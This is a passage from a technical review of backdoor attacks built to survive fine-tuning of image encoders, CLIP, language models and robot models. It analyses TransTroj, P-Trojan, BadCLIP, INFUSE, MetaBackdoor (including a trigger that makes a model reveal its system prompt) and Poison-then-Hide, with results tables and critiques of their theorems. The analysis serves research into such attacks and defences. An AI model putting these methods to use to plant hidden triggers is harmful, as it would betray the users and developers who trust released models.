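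CLIP is also the only encoder here that was not trained on ImageNet-1K, so the attack can succeed even when the shadow images don't come from the model's own training data. The accuracy loss was slightly larger for CLIP, though. With full fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 83.88% to 82.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.54% to 86.84% on Caltech 256.

On Caltech 256, a clean CLIP was more accurate with a frozen encoder (90.19%) than after full fine-tuning. A user who chose the more accurate method for this dataset would have left the attacker's weights unchanged.

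### Other triggers and smaller budgets

The test that replaced TransTroj's optimised trigger with a patch or faint stripes also covered random noise and a third dataset. These are the full results, with ResNet-18 as the encoder and "sunflower" as the target.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Stripes | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
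| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Optimised | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

Only the optimised trigger worked everywhere. Wang and colleagues conclude that the others failed because they didn't make triggered embeddings resemble those of the target class. This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why stripes worked well on both Caltech sets and not at all on CIFAR-100, or why the patch did the opposite. The amount of training doesn't explain these differences either. The patch kept most of its effect through a million CIFAR-100 pictures but had almost none after 139,000 from Caltech 101, where it may never have worked.

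The random noise was also at a disadvantage because it changed each pixel by at most 5. The optimised trigger apparently had a limit of 10, since its results are identical to those in the main experiment, which used that limit. Stronger noise might have done better, so the gap between the last two rows may overstate what optimisation contributes. The stripes are a fairer comparison because they could change a pixel by up to 10.

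The attack became much less successful when the limit on the trigger's strength was only 3, so retraining the encoder in stage two evidently can't make up for a trigger that is too weak. On Caltech 256, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of shadow images from 512 to 50,000. The attack worked well, with little loss of accuracy, when it had more than 10,000. Ten thousand images is less than 1% of ImageNet-1K's training set, so collecting enough is not a serious obstacle for an attacker.

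### Would the trigger work without the altered weights?

All of these tests include stage two. Wang and colleagues don't report testing the trigger alone on models fine-tuned from clean weights, in either the preprint or the published paper.

This is the most important gap in the experiments, because the claim of persistence is about the weights. If the trigger alone succeeded 30% of the time on Caltech 256, injection training would account for most of the 98.79% success rate, and the result would show that the attacker's changes to the weights had survived the user's training. If the trigger alone succeeded 95% of the time, the attack would mostly be an adversarial perturbation against an ordinary model. Its success after 20 epochs would then show very little about whether the attacker's changes had survived, since the attack would hardly need them.

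There is some evidence that stage two, which retrains the encoder, can plant a lasting backdoor by itself, at least on some datasets. The backdoored model classified 90.61% of striped pictures as sunflowers, and the effect survived 20 epochs of fine-tuning on Caltech 101. Nobody had optimised the stripes to look like a sunflower to the encoder, and a clean model would have no obvious reason to make this mistake, so the retraining must have created most of the effect. It is unclear how much stage two adds when the trigger is already good.

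The test of $\lambda$ may be further evidence on whether the trigger was enough on its own. Wang and colleagues found that neither very small nor very large values gave both a high attack success rate and good accuracy. Since large values reduced accuracy, small values presumably reduced the success rate. If $\lambda$ multiplied the backdoor loss, a very small value would have meant almost no backdoor training, and the low success rate would show that the trigger wasn't enough on its own. If the printed formula is right, the test isn't evidence either way.

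The closest evidence from other researchers is Lei and colleagues' attack on unmodified encoders, which was also meant to persist after fine-tuning. When the attacker had CIFAR-10 pictures and the user's task was STL10, a similar set of everyday objects, an average of 93.35% of the perturbed pictures received the intended label. This shows that a clean encoder can be very vulnerable to a targeted perturbation. But Lei and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every picture, so their rates can't substitute for the missing test.

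I would guess that the trigger alone has a real but much smaller effect than the full attack.

### Repeated runs, training settings and replication

Each attack success rate in TransTroj's tables is a single number, with no estimate of how much it would vary across repeated runs. Only the tests of two defences, reinitialising layers and pruning neurons, average over repeated trials.

Jin and colleagues ran each attack five times and calculated 95% confidence intervals, some of which were wide. On the aerial photographs, with ResNet-50, an older attack called FAB succeeded 25.31% of the time, plus or minus 8.38 points, while TransTroj succeeded 94.11% of the time, plus or minus 1.20 points. Rates near 100% leave less room for variation, and TransTroj exceeded 91% with three encoders on six datasets, so luck is very unlikely to explain its main results. The middling rates in the trigger comparison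 are less reliable. For example, the difference between 10.94% for the patch and 19.64% for random noise on Caltech 101 could easily be chance.

The choice of training settings is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate per encoder and always stopped after 20 epochs. Sha and colleagues removed BadEncoder's backdoor at a rate three times the highest one used here, and they needed much higher rates still for some other backdoors. TransTroj's flat curves suggest that more epochs at the same rate would change little, but they don't show what would happen at a higher rate, which a user might well choose for a task less like ImageNet.

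Independent replications would help with all of this, but there don't seem to be any yet. The comparison by Jin and colleagues would have suited one, since they fine-tuned whole models and repeated every run, but the four earlier attacks they chose were FAB, Hibernated Backdoor, Latent Backdoor and NeuBA, not TransTroj. TransTroj's code is public, so another group could run the attack and the missing test of its trigger on clean encoders.

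## Why alignment can resist fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues argue that the backdoor persists because the encoder gives a triggered picture nearly the same embedding as pictures of the target class, so the user's model will give it the same label. This is almost mathematically certain when the encoder is frozen. Full fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so the explanation needs a further argument in that case.

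### The margin bound for a frozen encoder

Suppose a real dog has the embedding $r$, a triggered cat has the embedding $a$, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two. For a linear head with weights $w$,

$$|w\cdot r-w\cdot a|=|w\cdot(r-a)|\le\|w\|\,\rho$$

because a dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths. If the dog scores $m$, the triggered cat scores at least $m-\|w\|\rho$. A head that recognises the dog with a margin larger than $\|w\|\rho$ will therefore also classify the triggered cat as a dog, whatever data the user trained it on.

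In the earlier example, the backdoored encoder puts the triggered cat at (0.98, 0.20) and the reference embedding is (1, 0), so $\rho$ is about 0.20. The head (1, −1) has length √2 and gives the reference a score of 1. The triggered cat must therefore score at least 1 − 1.41 × 0.20, or about 0.72, and it scores 0.78. The clean encoder puts the triggered cat at (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.63 from the reference, so the bound is only 0.11. For the head (1, −1.5), the clean encoder's bound is −0.14, which is too low to rule out a cat classification, and that head did classify the picture as a cat. Injection training raises this bound to 0.64.

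With more than two classes, the same inequality must hold against every other class, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. For a head with hidden layers, the maximum change in the score per unit of distance replaces $\|w\|$.

The bound uses distance, but TransTroj raises cosine similarity, which ignores length. A triggered cat at (4.9, 1) also has a similarity of 0.98 with the reference, but it is 4 units away, so the bound is useless even though the actual score is 3.9. If the head adds no constant to its scores, scaling both embeddings to length 1 avoids this problem without changing the sign of any score. A similarity of $c$ then corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2c}$, or 0.2 for a similarity of 0.98.

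The triggered picture also has to be close to *pictures* of the target class, because the user trains the classification head on pictures. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve earlier attacks on CLIP, with "banana" as the main target. When CLIP classified ImageNet pictures by comparing them with sentences, ten of the attacks succeeded between 33% and almost 100% of the time. With a linear head on the frozen encoder, nine of those ten fell below 2% (a plain patch fell from 97.00% to 0.19%), while BadCLIP, the forerunner of BadCLIP++, kept a rate of 76.00%. Many of the nine had probably moved triggered pictures close to a sentence about bananas but not close enough to photographs of them. TransTroj, which moves triggered pictures close to photographs, kept a rate of 100% with CLIP's encoder frozen.

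### What changes when the encoder moves

Full fine-tuning moves both embeddings. If the triggered cat moves by $u$ and the dog by $v$, their new distance is at most

$$\rho+\|u-v\|$$

Movement shared by the two embeddings does not weaken the backdoor, however large it is. With a head of length √2 and a margin of 1, the bound guarantees the attacker's label as long as the embeddings move less than about 0.5 relative to each other.

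A dog and a triggered cat that have the same embedding at release can move differently during fine-tuning, because they contain different pixels and may reach that embedding through different parts of the network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* proves this for a model with a linear encoder and a linear head. Fine-tuning this model changes how the encoder treats directions that occur in the user's data, but leaves the embedding of any direction at right angles to all of that data unchanged. In experiments with deep networks, fine-tuning also changed the features of pictures similar to the training data more than those of other pictures. The user's data doesn't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning could likewise change the encoder's response to the trigger less than its response to the user's pictures.

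Suppose the encoder in the example is linear, so the triggered cat's embedding is the clean cat's embedding, (0, 1), plus the trigger's contribution, (0.98, −0.80). The user's training then rotates the embeddings of all clean pictures clockwise by 53 degrees and rotates the head with them, to (−0.2, −1.4). Clean pictures keep the same scores, but the triggered cat's score depends on whether the trigger's contribution has rotated too.

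| After the user's training | Embedding | Dog score minus cat score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 |
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | −1 |
| Triggered cat, trigger's contribution unchanged | (1.78, −0.20) | −0.08 |
| Triggered cat, trigger's contribution also turned | (0.75, −0.66) | 0.78 |

The backdoor works exactly as well as it did at release if the contribution turns with everything else, but fails if the contribution stays where it was.

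As Wang and colleagues claim, fine-tuning doesn't change pre-indistinguishability, but that doesn't ensure the backdoor survives. In both versions of the triggered cat above, the similarity in the clean encoder is 0.8, but only one version keeps the backdoor. Pre-indistinguishability can matter only if it makes the trigger more likely to move with the target class.

In the example, the triggered cat would still be a "dog" after a turn of up to about 50 degrees, even if the trigger's contribution had not moved at all. A backdoor with a wide margin might therefore survive because gentle fine-tuning doesn't move the encoder far. Some careful users would move it even less. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features* recommends training the head first and then the whole model, which changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. This improves accuracy on unfamiliar data,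 but it would probably also help a backdoor survive.

### How the user's data could rehearse the trigger

Wang and colleagues suggest why the trigger might move with the target class during fine-tuning. They argue that if the trigger resembles that class, pictures of the class in the user's data could sustain the backdoor. For example, if the target class is dogs, training on pictures of dogs would reinforce the features that the trigger imitates.

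Updates to the head could explain this resistance. When the user trains the head on a dog that scores too low, the update adds a small multiple of the dog's embedding to $w$. This raises the triggered cat's score in proportion to the dot product of the two embeddings, 1 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.98, so the triggered cat gains almost as much as the dog. Training on an ordinary cat subtracts a multiple of (0, 1), which lowers the triggered cat's score by only 0.20 times that multiple. If the corrections are equally large, one dog raises the triggered cat's score almost five times as much as one ordinary cat lowers it. In the clean encoder, where the triggered cat is at (0.8, 0.6), the ratio would be only 1.3.

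Much the same calculation applies inside the encoder. For a fully connected layer, let $h$ be the numbers that enter the layer for a picture, and $q$ the gradient of that picture's error with respect to the layer's outputs. A small training step on picture 1, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the error on picture 2, through that layer, by about

$$-\eta\,(q_1\cdot q_2)(h_1\cdot h_2)$$

Training on a dog picture strengthens the backdoor if the dog picture and the triggered picture activate overlapping units and need a similar correction. If they share no active units, the second factor is zero and the training has no effect on the backdoor, as in the toy model, where clean data could not change it.

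This reveals a gap in the rehearsal argument. Similar final embeddings guarantee overlap only at the head. In earlier layers, an optimised pattern might activate units that no picture of a real dog activates and still produce the dog embedding. The word "resemblance" also overstates how much such patterns look like dogs. In an experiment on pictures of letters, *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that a universal perturbation computed for a fine-tuned model had no recognisable content.

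The rest of the user's data also works against the trigger. A picture of a cat with the trigger added still shows a cat, and every ordinary cat picture trains the model to label what it shows as "cat". In CIFAR-100, only 500 of the 50,000 training pictures are sunflowers, yet TransTroj's sunflower backdoor worked on every test picture after 20 epochs. Either those 500 pictures were enough to sustain it, or the other 49,500 hardly affected it.

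The formula may also explain a disagreement about forgetting. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites earlier work in which a closer match between an old task and a new one made forgetting worse. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, cite other work that found the opposite. Both can be true, because overlapping units amplify whatever the model learns from the new task. The overlap protects the old behaviour when the two tasks need similar corrections and speeds up forgetting when they need opposite ones. Shen's triggers "great" and "bad" probably faded because the tasks needed opposite corrections.

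Liang and colleagues tried to formalize the rehearsal argument as a theorem. Suppose the average triggered embedding is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target class's average, which is a distance $m$ from the average of the other classes. Their theorem states that if $m>\kappa\varepsilon$, the gradients of the clean error and the backdoor error do not oppose each other, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly changes to the weights move embeddings in different directions. In the running example, $m$ is 1.41 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.20, so the condition holds if $\kappa$ is below about 7. In a real encoder with hundreds of dimensions, $\kappa$ could be much higher.

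The theorem also uses a single matrix to describe how weight changes move the embeddings in a batch, so it has no separate terms for how the same change moves triggered and clean pictures. That difference is what breaks the backdoor in the table above. The theorem's conclusion that the gradients don't oppose each other is also weak, because it allows them to be at right angles. In that case, the bound on a single training step still allows the backdoor error to rise slightly, and these increases could add up over thousands of steps.

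### P-Trojan

Cui and colleagues made gradient alignment an explicit goal of P-Trojan, their attack on language models. The trigger is a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) at the end of a prompt, meant to make the model respond with "sorry, I cannot answer that."

The attacker first chooses a target task and measures two gradients at the outputs of the model's last layer. $G_c$ comes from the error on clean prompts with correct answers, and $G_b$ from the error on the same kind of prompts with the trigger and the refusal as the desired answer. A search over possible tokens looks for the trigger $\tau$ that makes the two gradients point in the most similar directions:

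$$\tau^*=\arg\max_\tau\frac{G_b\cdot G_c}{\|G_b\|\,\|G_c\|}$$

The attacker then trains the model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. The idea is that when users later train on clean examples of the task, they will also lower the backdoor error. (The paper's pseudocode compares gradients on the weights, although the text argues for the much smaller gradients at the last layer, so it isn't entirely clear which ones the experiments used.)

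The experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-1B. The target task was SST-2, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative, and 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples contained the trigger. A simulated user then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean SST-2 data as a "cleanup" and then on two unrelated tasks, school mathematics (GSM8K) and writing short programs (MBPP). Each round consisted of three passes over the data.

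Cui and colleagues compared the attack success rate of P-Trojan with those of a fixed string of rare tokens (BadNet), a trigger optimised only to make the model produce the refusal (BadNet-CE), and an attack that edits the weights directly (BadEdit).

| Model | Attack | At release | After cleanup | After maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 15% |
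| | BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BadNet-CE, the most useful comparison, also had an optimised trigger and worked perfectly at release, but it faded in all three models after fine-tuning. Optimising the trigger is therefore not enough to make a backdoor survive, and what the attacker optimises it for makes a large difference.

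P-Trojan also survived several variations of the experiment on the larger Qwen model. Its final success rate was 98% when the user did the unrelated tasks before the cleanup. The rate was 100% when the attacker targeted the mathematics task instead of SST-2, and also after fine-tuning on a five-class version of the sentiment task.

A user might still have noticed that Qwen2.5-1.5B was less accurate with the P-Trojan backdoor. It ended up with 41.00% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 58.91% without a backdoor, and 87.79% on SST-2, compared with 93.64%. The other two models lost little or no accuracy in mathematics.

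### Two gradient similarities and a faulty theorem

The direct evidence that gradient alignment helps a backdoor resist fine-tuning consists of two measurements. BadNet's trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20 with the clean task, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the cleanup. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Two triggers can't establish a relationship, since they may differ in other ways. The paper doesn't report a similarity for BadNet-CE, which would have added a third point.

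Cui and colleagues say that at a similarity of 0.20, learning the clean task conflicts with the backdoor. But that similarity is positive, so by their own argument a small enough step on clean data should have strengthened BadNet's backdoor slightly. Something else must have weakened it. The similarity may have changed during training, the steps may have been too large for the argument to apply, or the gradients at the last layer may not predict the gradients on the weights well.

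Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that similar gradients keep the backdoor error $\mathcal L_b$ close to the clean error $\mathcal L_c$:

$$|\mathcal L_b-\mathcal L_c|\le\beta R\sqrt{2-2\cos(G_b,G_c)}$$

Here $\beta$ limits how fast the errors can change, and $R$ is the diameter of the space of embeddings. If the gradients point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the right-hand side is 0, so the two errors would have to be equal. This can't be right in general, because if one error is always the other plus 5, their gradients are identical but the errors are still 5 apart.

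The proof goes wrong in two places. It calculates the difference between the errors by adding up the difference between their gradients along a path, but it leaves out the difference that already existed at the start of the path. It also sets the length of both gradients to $\beta$, which is only an upper limit. Parallel gradients of lengths 1 and 0.5 differ by 0.5, while the formula treats them as equal. With both mistakes repaired, the bound is

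$$|\mathcal L_b-\mathcal L_c|\le|\mathcal L_b^0-\mathcal L_c^0|+R\,\sup\|G_b-G_c\|$$

where the first term is the gap at the start and the second uses the largest difference between the gradients along the path. A high cosine alone makes neither term small.

A corollary about fine-tuning is closer to a standard result. It states that if the user's training changes the weights by a distance of at most $\Delta$, the backdoor error rises by at most

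$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-v\,\Delta\,G\cos(G_b,G_c)$$

where $G$ limits the length of the gradients and $v$ converts gradients at the last layer into gradients on the weights. If $\beta$ and $vG$ are both 1, a similarity of 0.20 guarantees that the backdoor error falls for steps shorter than 0.4, and a similarity of 0.60 does so for steps up to 1.2. Better alignment therefore allows larger steps. But the proof assumes that the user moves straight along the clean task's gradient, which isn't true for mathematics or code. It also uses the same $v$ for clean and triggered prompts, much as Liang's theorem uses one matrix for both.

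### Evidence for rehearsal in P-Trojan's results

Another of Cui's experiments tests rehearsal more directly. In the main results for the two larger models, the user mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 examples into the training on mathematics and code, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. When Cui and colleagues left these examples out on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate was 67% instead of 100%, so clean examples of the attacker's chosen task helped preserve the backdoor.

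The extra SST-2 examples may have helped only by keeping the model from changing too much. In the same experiment, a method that freezes part of the network also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100% without using any SST-2 examples in this round, although accuracy on the programming task fell to 9.80%. SST-2 accuracy was 80.83% after ordinary training, 87.79% with the extra examples and 94.95% with partial freezing. Both methods that preserved more SST-2 accuracy than ordinary training also preserved the backdoor better. This fits rehearsal, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the backdoor survives as long as the weights stay close to where the attacker left them.

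*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* supports the simpler account for language models. It reports that ordinary poisoning often leaves the model in a narrow region of low backdoor error, so modest changes to the weights can destroy the backdoor. Its attack, BAD-BOOM, widens this region, and the resulting backdoor survived clean fine-tuning on three different tasks. TransTroj's injection training may have a similar effect by giving the triggered picture a wide margin.

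### A test that would separate the explanations

TransTroj's results have at least three possible explanations. Training on the user's pictures of the target class may reinforce the backdoor, the backdoor may be robust to the changes fine-tuning makes, or the trigger may fool any model derived from the same clean encoder. The last is plausible because *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* found that universal perturbations computed on a pre-trained model also fooled models fine-tuned from it.

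One could separate them by fine-tuning three encoders in the same way. The first would be the clean encoder, which is the control missing from Wang's experiments, and the other two would be copies of the backdoored one. The training data would include sunflowers for the clean encoder and for one of the copies. For the other copy, the researcher would replace the sunflowers with equally many pictures of another class, so that the amount of training stays the same. Since that model would have no "sunflower" label, the researcher would then freeze all three encoders, train a new head on each with sunflowers included, and measure the attack success rate. If only one explanation were true, the results should look like this:

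| Explanation | Clean encoder, with sunflowers | Backdoored encoder, with sunflowers | Backdoored encoder, without sunflowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Low | High | Low |
| Tolerance of weight changes | Low | High | High |
| Trigger fools related models | High | High | High |

The truth could well be a mixture, so measuring the embeddings would help too. After every epoch, the researcher could record how far the embeddings of triggered pictures and real sunflowers have moved relative to each other, and whether a training step on sunflowers lowers the backdoor error more than a step on other classes. Wang and colleagues plotted triggered embeddings in the clean and the backdoored encoder, but the prediction from the rehearsal argument is about the encoder after fine-tuning.

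## Later attacks and the limits of persistence

TransTroj is designed to keep triggered images close to the target class as the user's training changes the encoder, while P-Trojan is designed to make that training reinforce the backdoor. Other attackers have tried to make backdoors persist by placing them in weights that fine-tuning barely changes, tying them to a property that every input has, or optimising the trigger on models they have already fine-tuned. These attacks were tested in such different ways that a higher success rate doesn't always mean a more durable backdoor.

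### BadCLIP and its successor

Among these attacks, BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024) is the most similar to TransTroj. Its trigger is a small patch in the middle of the picture, and the target in the main tests is "banana". The attacker first uses the clean CLIP to adjust the patch until pictures containing it have embeddings close to those of captions about bananas and photographs of bananas. The attacker then continues CLIP's training on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which have the patch and a caption about bananas.

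Matching the captions is meant to keep the weight changes small, so that the backdoor is harder to detect. Matching the photographs is meant to stop clean training from removing it because, as in the rehearsal argument, a user who trains on real bananas would be training on nearly the same embeddings.

Liang and colleagues report that after clean fine-tuning, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of competing attacks. *CleanerCLIP* (2024), which proposes a new defence, gives BadCLIP as its main example of an attack that defeats existing fine-tuning defences. But TransTroj survived a different kind of fine-tuning. In the BadCLIP test, according to the *Supplementary Material of "BadCLIP"* (2024), the defender used 10,000 clean pairs from the same collection as the attacker's data and kept CLIP's original task of matching pictures with captions. A user who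 adapts CLIP to a new set of classes changes the task as well as the data.

The supplement also contains a short proof that clean training can't make the model forget the backdoor. Like the later theorem for BadCLIP++, it requires that the gradients of the clean and backdoor errors not oppose each other. However, the proof assumes this instead of deriving it, on the grounds that the poisoned pairs resemble real pairs for the target class. Liang and colleagues also state that the clean data doesn't include the target label, in which case it would contain no real banana pairs to reinforce the backdoor.

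A trigger's structure, as well as its resemblance to the target, can help it survive in CLIP. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) compares random-noise triggers with structured ones such as stripes. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on clean pairs with an additional training objective, worked well against the noise, but the structured triggers mostly kept high success rates. The stripes had not been optimised to resemble the target class, banana. Wang's striped trigger likewise survived on Caltech 101 without resembling its target class, sunflower.

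BadCLIP++ tries to stabilise the weights as well as the embeddings. During injection training, Liang and colleagues pull triggered images into a tight cluster around the target and steer the weights towards a wide region where the backdoor error stays low. They report a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Some of these retrain the model, but others only filter the training data or check inputs, so the figure doesn't measure persistence alone.

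### INFUSE and the weights that stay put

An attacker could also store the backdoor where the user's training has little effect. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inject Once Survive Later* with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that output movements or read the robot's own position. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the rest. The trigger is an ordinary object in the scene, such as a blue mug.

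After clean fine-tuning of OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack. On a second model, π0.5, the rates were 85.9% and 45.2%. BadVLA was at a disadvantage because it was designed for attackers who can influence the user's fine-tuning. A fairer comparison is between versions of INFUSE that put the same backdoor in different places. Training it into the whole model gave a success rate of 42.2%, and training it only into the parts that change most during fine-tuning gave 10.8%. The last figure may be low partly because the backdoor was weak from the start, since those parts can respond to a mug only if the frozen image-processing parts pass on enough information about it.

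"Success" here means that the robot fails at its task. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from task success rates $S$ of the attacked and the clean model, with and without the trigger:

$$\text{ASR}=\left(1-\frac{S^{\text{attacked}}_{\text{trigger}}}{S^{\text{clean}}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S^{\text{attacked}}_{\text{no trigger}}}{S^{\text{clean}}_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

On one group of tasks, the attacked robot succeeded 2.0% of the time with the mug in view, compared with 96.2% for a clean robot. Without the mug, the attacked robot succeeded 95.6% of the time and the clean robot 96.9%, so the ASR is 0.979 × 0.987, or 96.6%. A robot that freezes or misses its target would score as well as one that makes a movement the attacker chose, so this goal is easier than TransTroj's, which is to make the model predict a single target class.

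Zhou and colleagues measured the stability of OpenVLA's parts on the same LIBERO tasks that they later used to test persistence, which gave their attacker an advantage that a real one might not have. Users with very different robots or tasks might change other parts of the model.

TransTroj changes the whole encoder without selecting stable parts. INFUSE's measurements suggest that fine-tuning may change an encoder little compared with the parts that follow it, which would favour the explanation that TransTroj's backdoor survives because it tolerates small changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because BadEncoder's backdoor is also in the encoder and didn't survive.

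### MetaBackdoor and a trigger that clean data contains

In the first toy model, clean training couldn't affect the backdoor because the trigger never appeared in the clean data. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a language-model backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Every clean example has a length, so ordinary data can contain the trigger together with the correct answer.

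To test persistence, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input exceeded about 64 tokens, and at 67 tokens it did so every time. After they fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the success rate fell to about 40%. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a user would have had no reason for suspicion. A clean model would hardly ever recite its system prompt in response to a news article, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the remaining 40%.

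Part of the loss may have come from clean data that contradicted the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples of the triggering length to the attacker's own training data, the success rate of a backdoor tied to one exact length fell to 78.12%, while a backdoor that responded to any length above a threshold still reached 94.90%. The loss may also have occurred because a news classifier doesn't need to know how long the text is. Information about length had partly faded in the final layers of a clean classifier, but a backdoored one preserved it completely. Fine-tuning on news may have caused some of the same fading in the backdoored model. The single test, on one new task, can't separate these two causes.

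### How Poison-then-Hide works

The attacks described so far are active in the published model and have to survive the user's training. Poison-then-Hide, by Jin and colleagues, is meant to stay dormant until the user has fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean data.

The attacker needs to know more than TransTroj's does. They have to anticipate the user's kind of task and collect labelled pictures for it, for example chest X-rays if they expect the user to detect pneumonia. With these they fine-tune several models of their own, as stand-ins for the user's, and look for a faint pattern $\delta$ that works on all of them:

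$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8}\;\mathcal L_{\text{base}}(\delta)+\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_K$ are the stand-ins, usually ten of them. The first term is small when the original model does not assign triggered pictures to the target class $t$, and the second is small when the stand-ins do. The pattern may change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. TransTroj's trigger has a similar limit of 10, but its attacker optimises it on the clean encoder alone and never checks how it works after fine-tuning.

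Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the collected pictures. About 95% are clean and correctly labeled, and 5% have the trigger and the target label. Before publishing the encoder, the attacker trains it again to suppress its response to the trigger.

It is unclear why the user's training brings the response back, and Jin and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain it. Their theory shows only that the backdoor works if the user's model ends up close enough to one of the stand-ins. The bound on the distance between them contains the factor $(1+\eta L)^T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is a limit on how quickly the gradients can change and $T$ is the number of training steps. With $\eta L = 0.01$, this factor is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000, so the guarantee is of little use for a long fine-tuning run.

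### Results and two near-ties

Jin and colleagues compared the attack with older ones that should also activate after fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor is designed to align the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor, and FAB is designed to find weights that become a working backdoor when someone trains them further. The table gives conventional attack success rates, averaged over five runs. The user's data came from the same source as the attacker's but was meant not to overlap with it.

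| Encoder and user's task | Poison-then-Hide, at release | Poison-then-Hide, fine-tuned | Hibernated, fine-tuned | FAB, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7.24% | 54.10% | 53.81% | 52.33% |
| ResNet-50, aerial photographs | 0.01% | 87.05% | 12.30% | 22.40% |
| CLIP, aerial photographs | 6.11% | 60.41% | 2.10% | 2.01% |
| ResNet-50, tissue images | 57.63% | 97.78% | 97.33% | 97.42% |
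| CLIP, tissue images | 12.90% | 73.30% | 53.10% | 59.88% |

Poison-then-Hide did far better than the other two attacks on the aerial photographs, which have 45 classes and a base rate of about 2%. But on house numbers (an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on SVHN) and on the tissue images with ResNet-50, the differences between the three attacks were well within the uncertainty. The paper's main figure, an average lead of 64%, doesn't show this variation. Compared with the better of the two older attacks in each row, the lead ranges from 0.3 to 65 points.

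The low attack success rates at release are weak evidence that the backdoor is dormant. The released ResNet-50 classified only 2.09% of the aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. A model that can't yet assign a task's labels can't reliably assign the attacker's label either, so a low rate doesn't show that the embeddings of triggered pictures look normal.

Poison-then-Hide also worked when the user's pictures came from a different collection. The attacker used one set of aerial photographs, RESISC, and the user fine-tuned on another, UC Merced, with "parking lot" as the target in both. The flip rate, which counts only pictures that the trigger moves into the target class, was 87.46% with ResNet-50, 48.91% with CLIP and 39.74% with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The best older attack reached 17.93% with ResNet-50. Poison-then-Hide's conventional rate with ResNet-50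 was 94.11%. Jin and colleagues cite TransTroj but did not test it.

### Learning the user's task first

Jin and colleagues think the attack persists largely because the encoder learns a task like the user's along with the backdoor. During injection training on aerial photographs, the backdoor's success rate passed 90% while accuracy on clean images was still near 20%. They saved versions of the model at different levels of clean accuracy and fine-tuned each one. Versions with higher clean accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have higher attack success rates afterward, with a correlation of 0.54.

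This fits the idea that clean training changes an encoder less when it already knows the task, and that the backdoor comes to share features with the clean task. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. The more accurate versions had presumably also trained longer on the backdoor, which might explain part of the effect, since a backdoor could keep getting stronger without a visible change in a success rate already close to 100%.

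Knowing the task isn't enough. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on the aerial photographs before fine-tuning, but its success rate afterwards was 12.30%. For this attack, accuracy before fine-tuning and success rate afterwards were negatively correlated (−0.46).

The number of stand-in models and the length of their training also mattered. In tests on house numbers, a trigger optimised on one stand-in was unreliable, but a trigger optimised on five worked almost as well as one optimised on ten. With five stand-ins trained for only 250 steps, the success rate was 25.75%, about half the rate with better-trained ones.

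### Handwritten digits and reappearing pictures

Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor for the digit 2 using SVHN's photographs of house numbers, then tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits to see how different the user's data can be. Both datasets contain the same ten digits, but the pictures look very different.

| User fine-tunes on | Test pictures | Accuracy | Labelled "2" without trigger | Labelled "2" with trigger | Flip rate |
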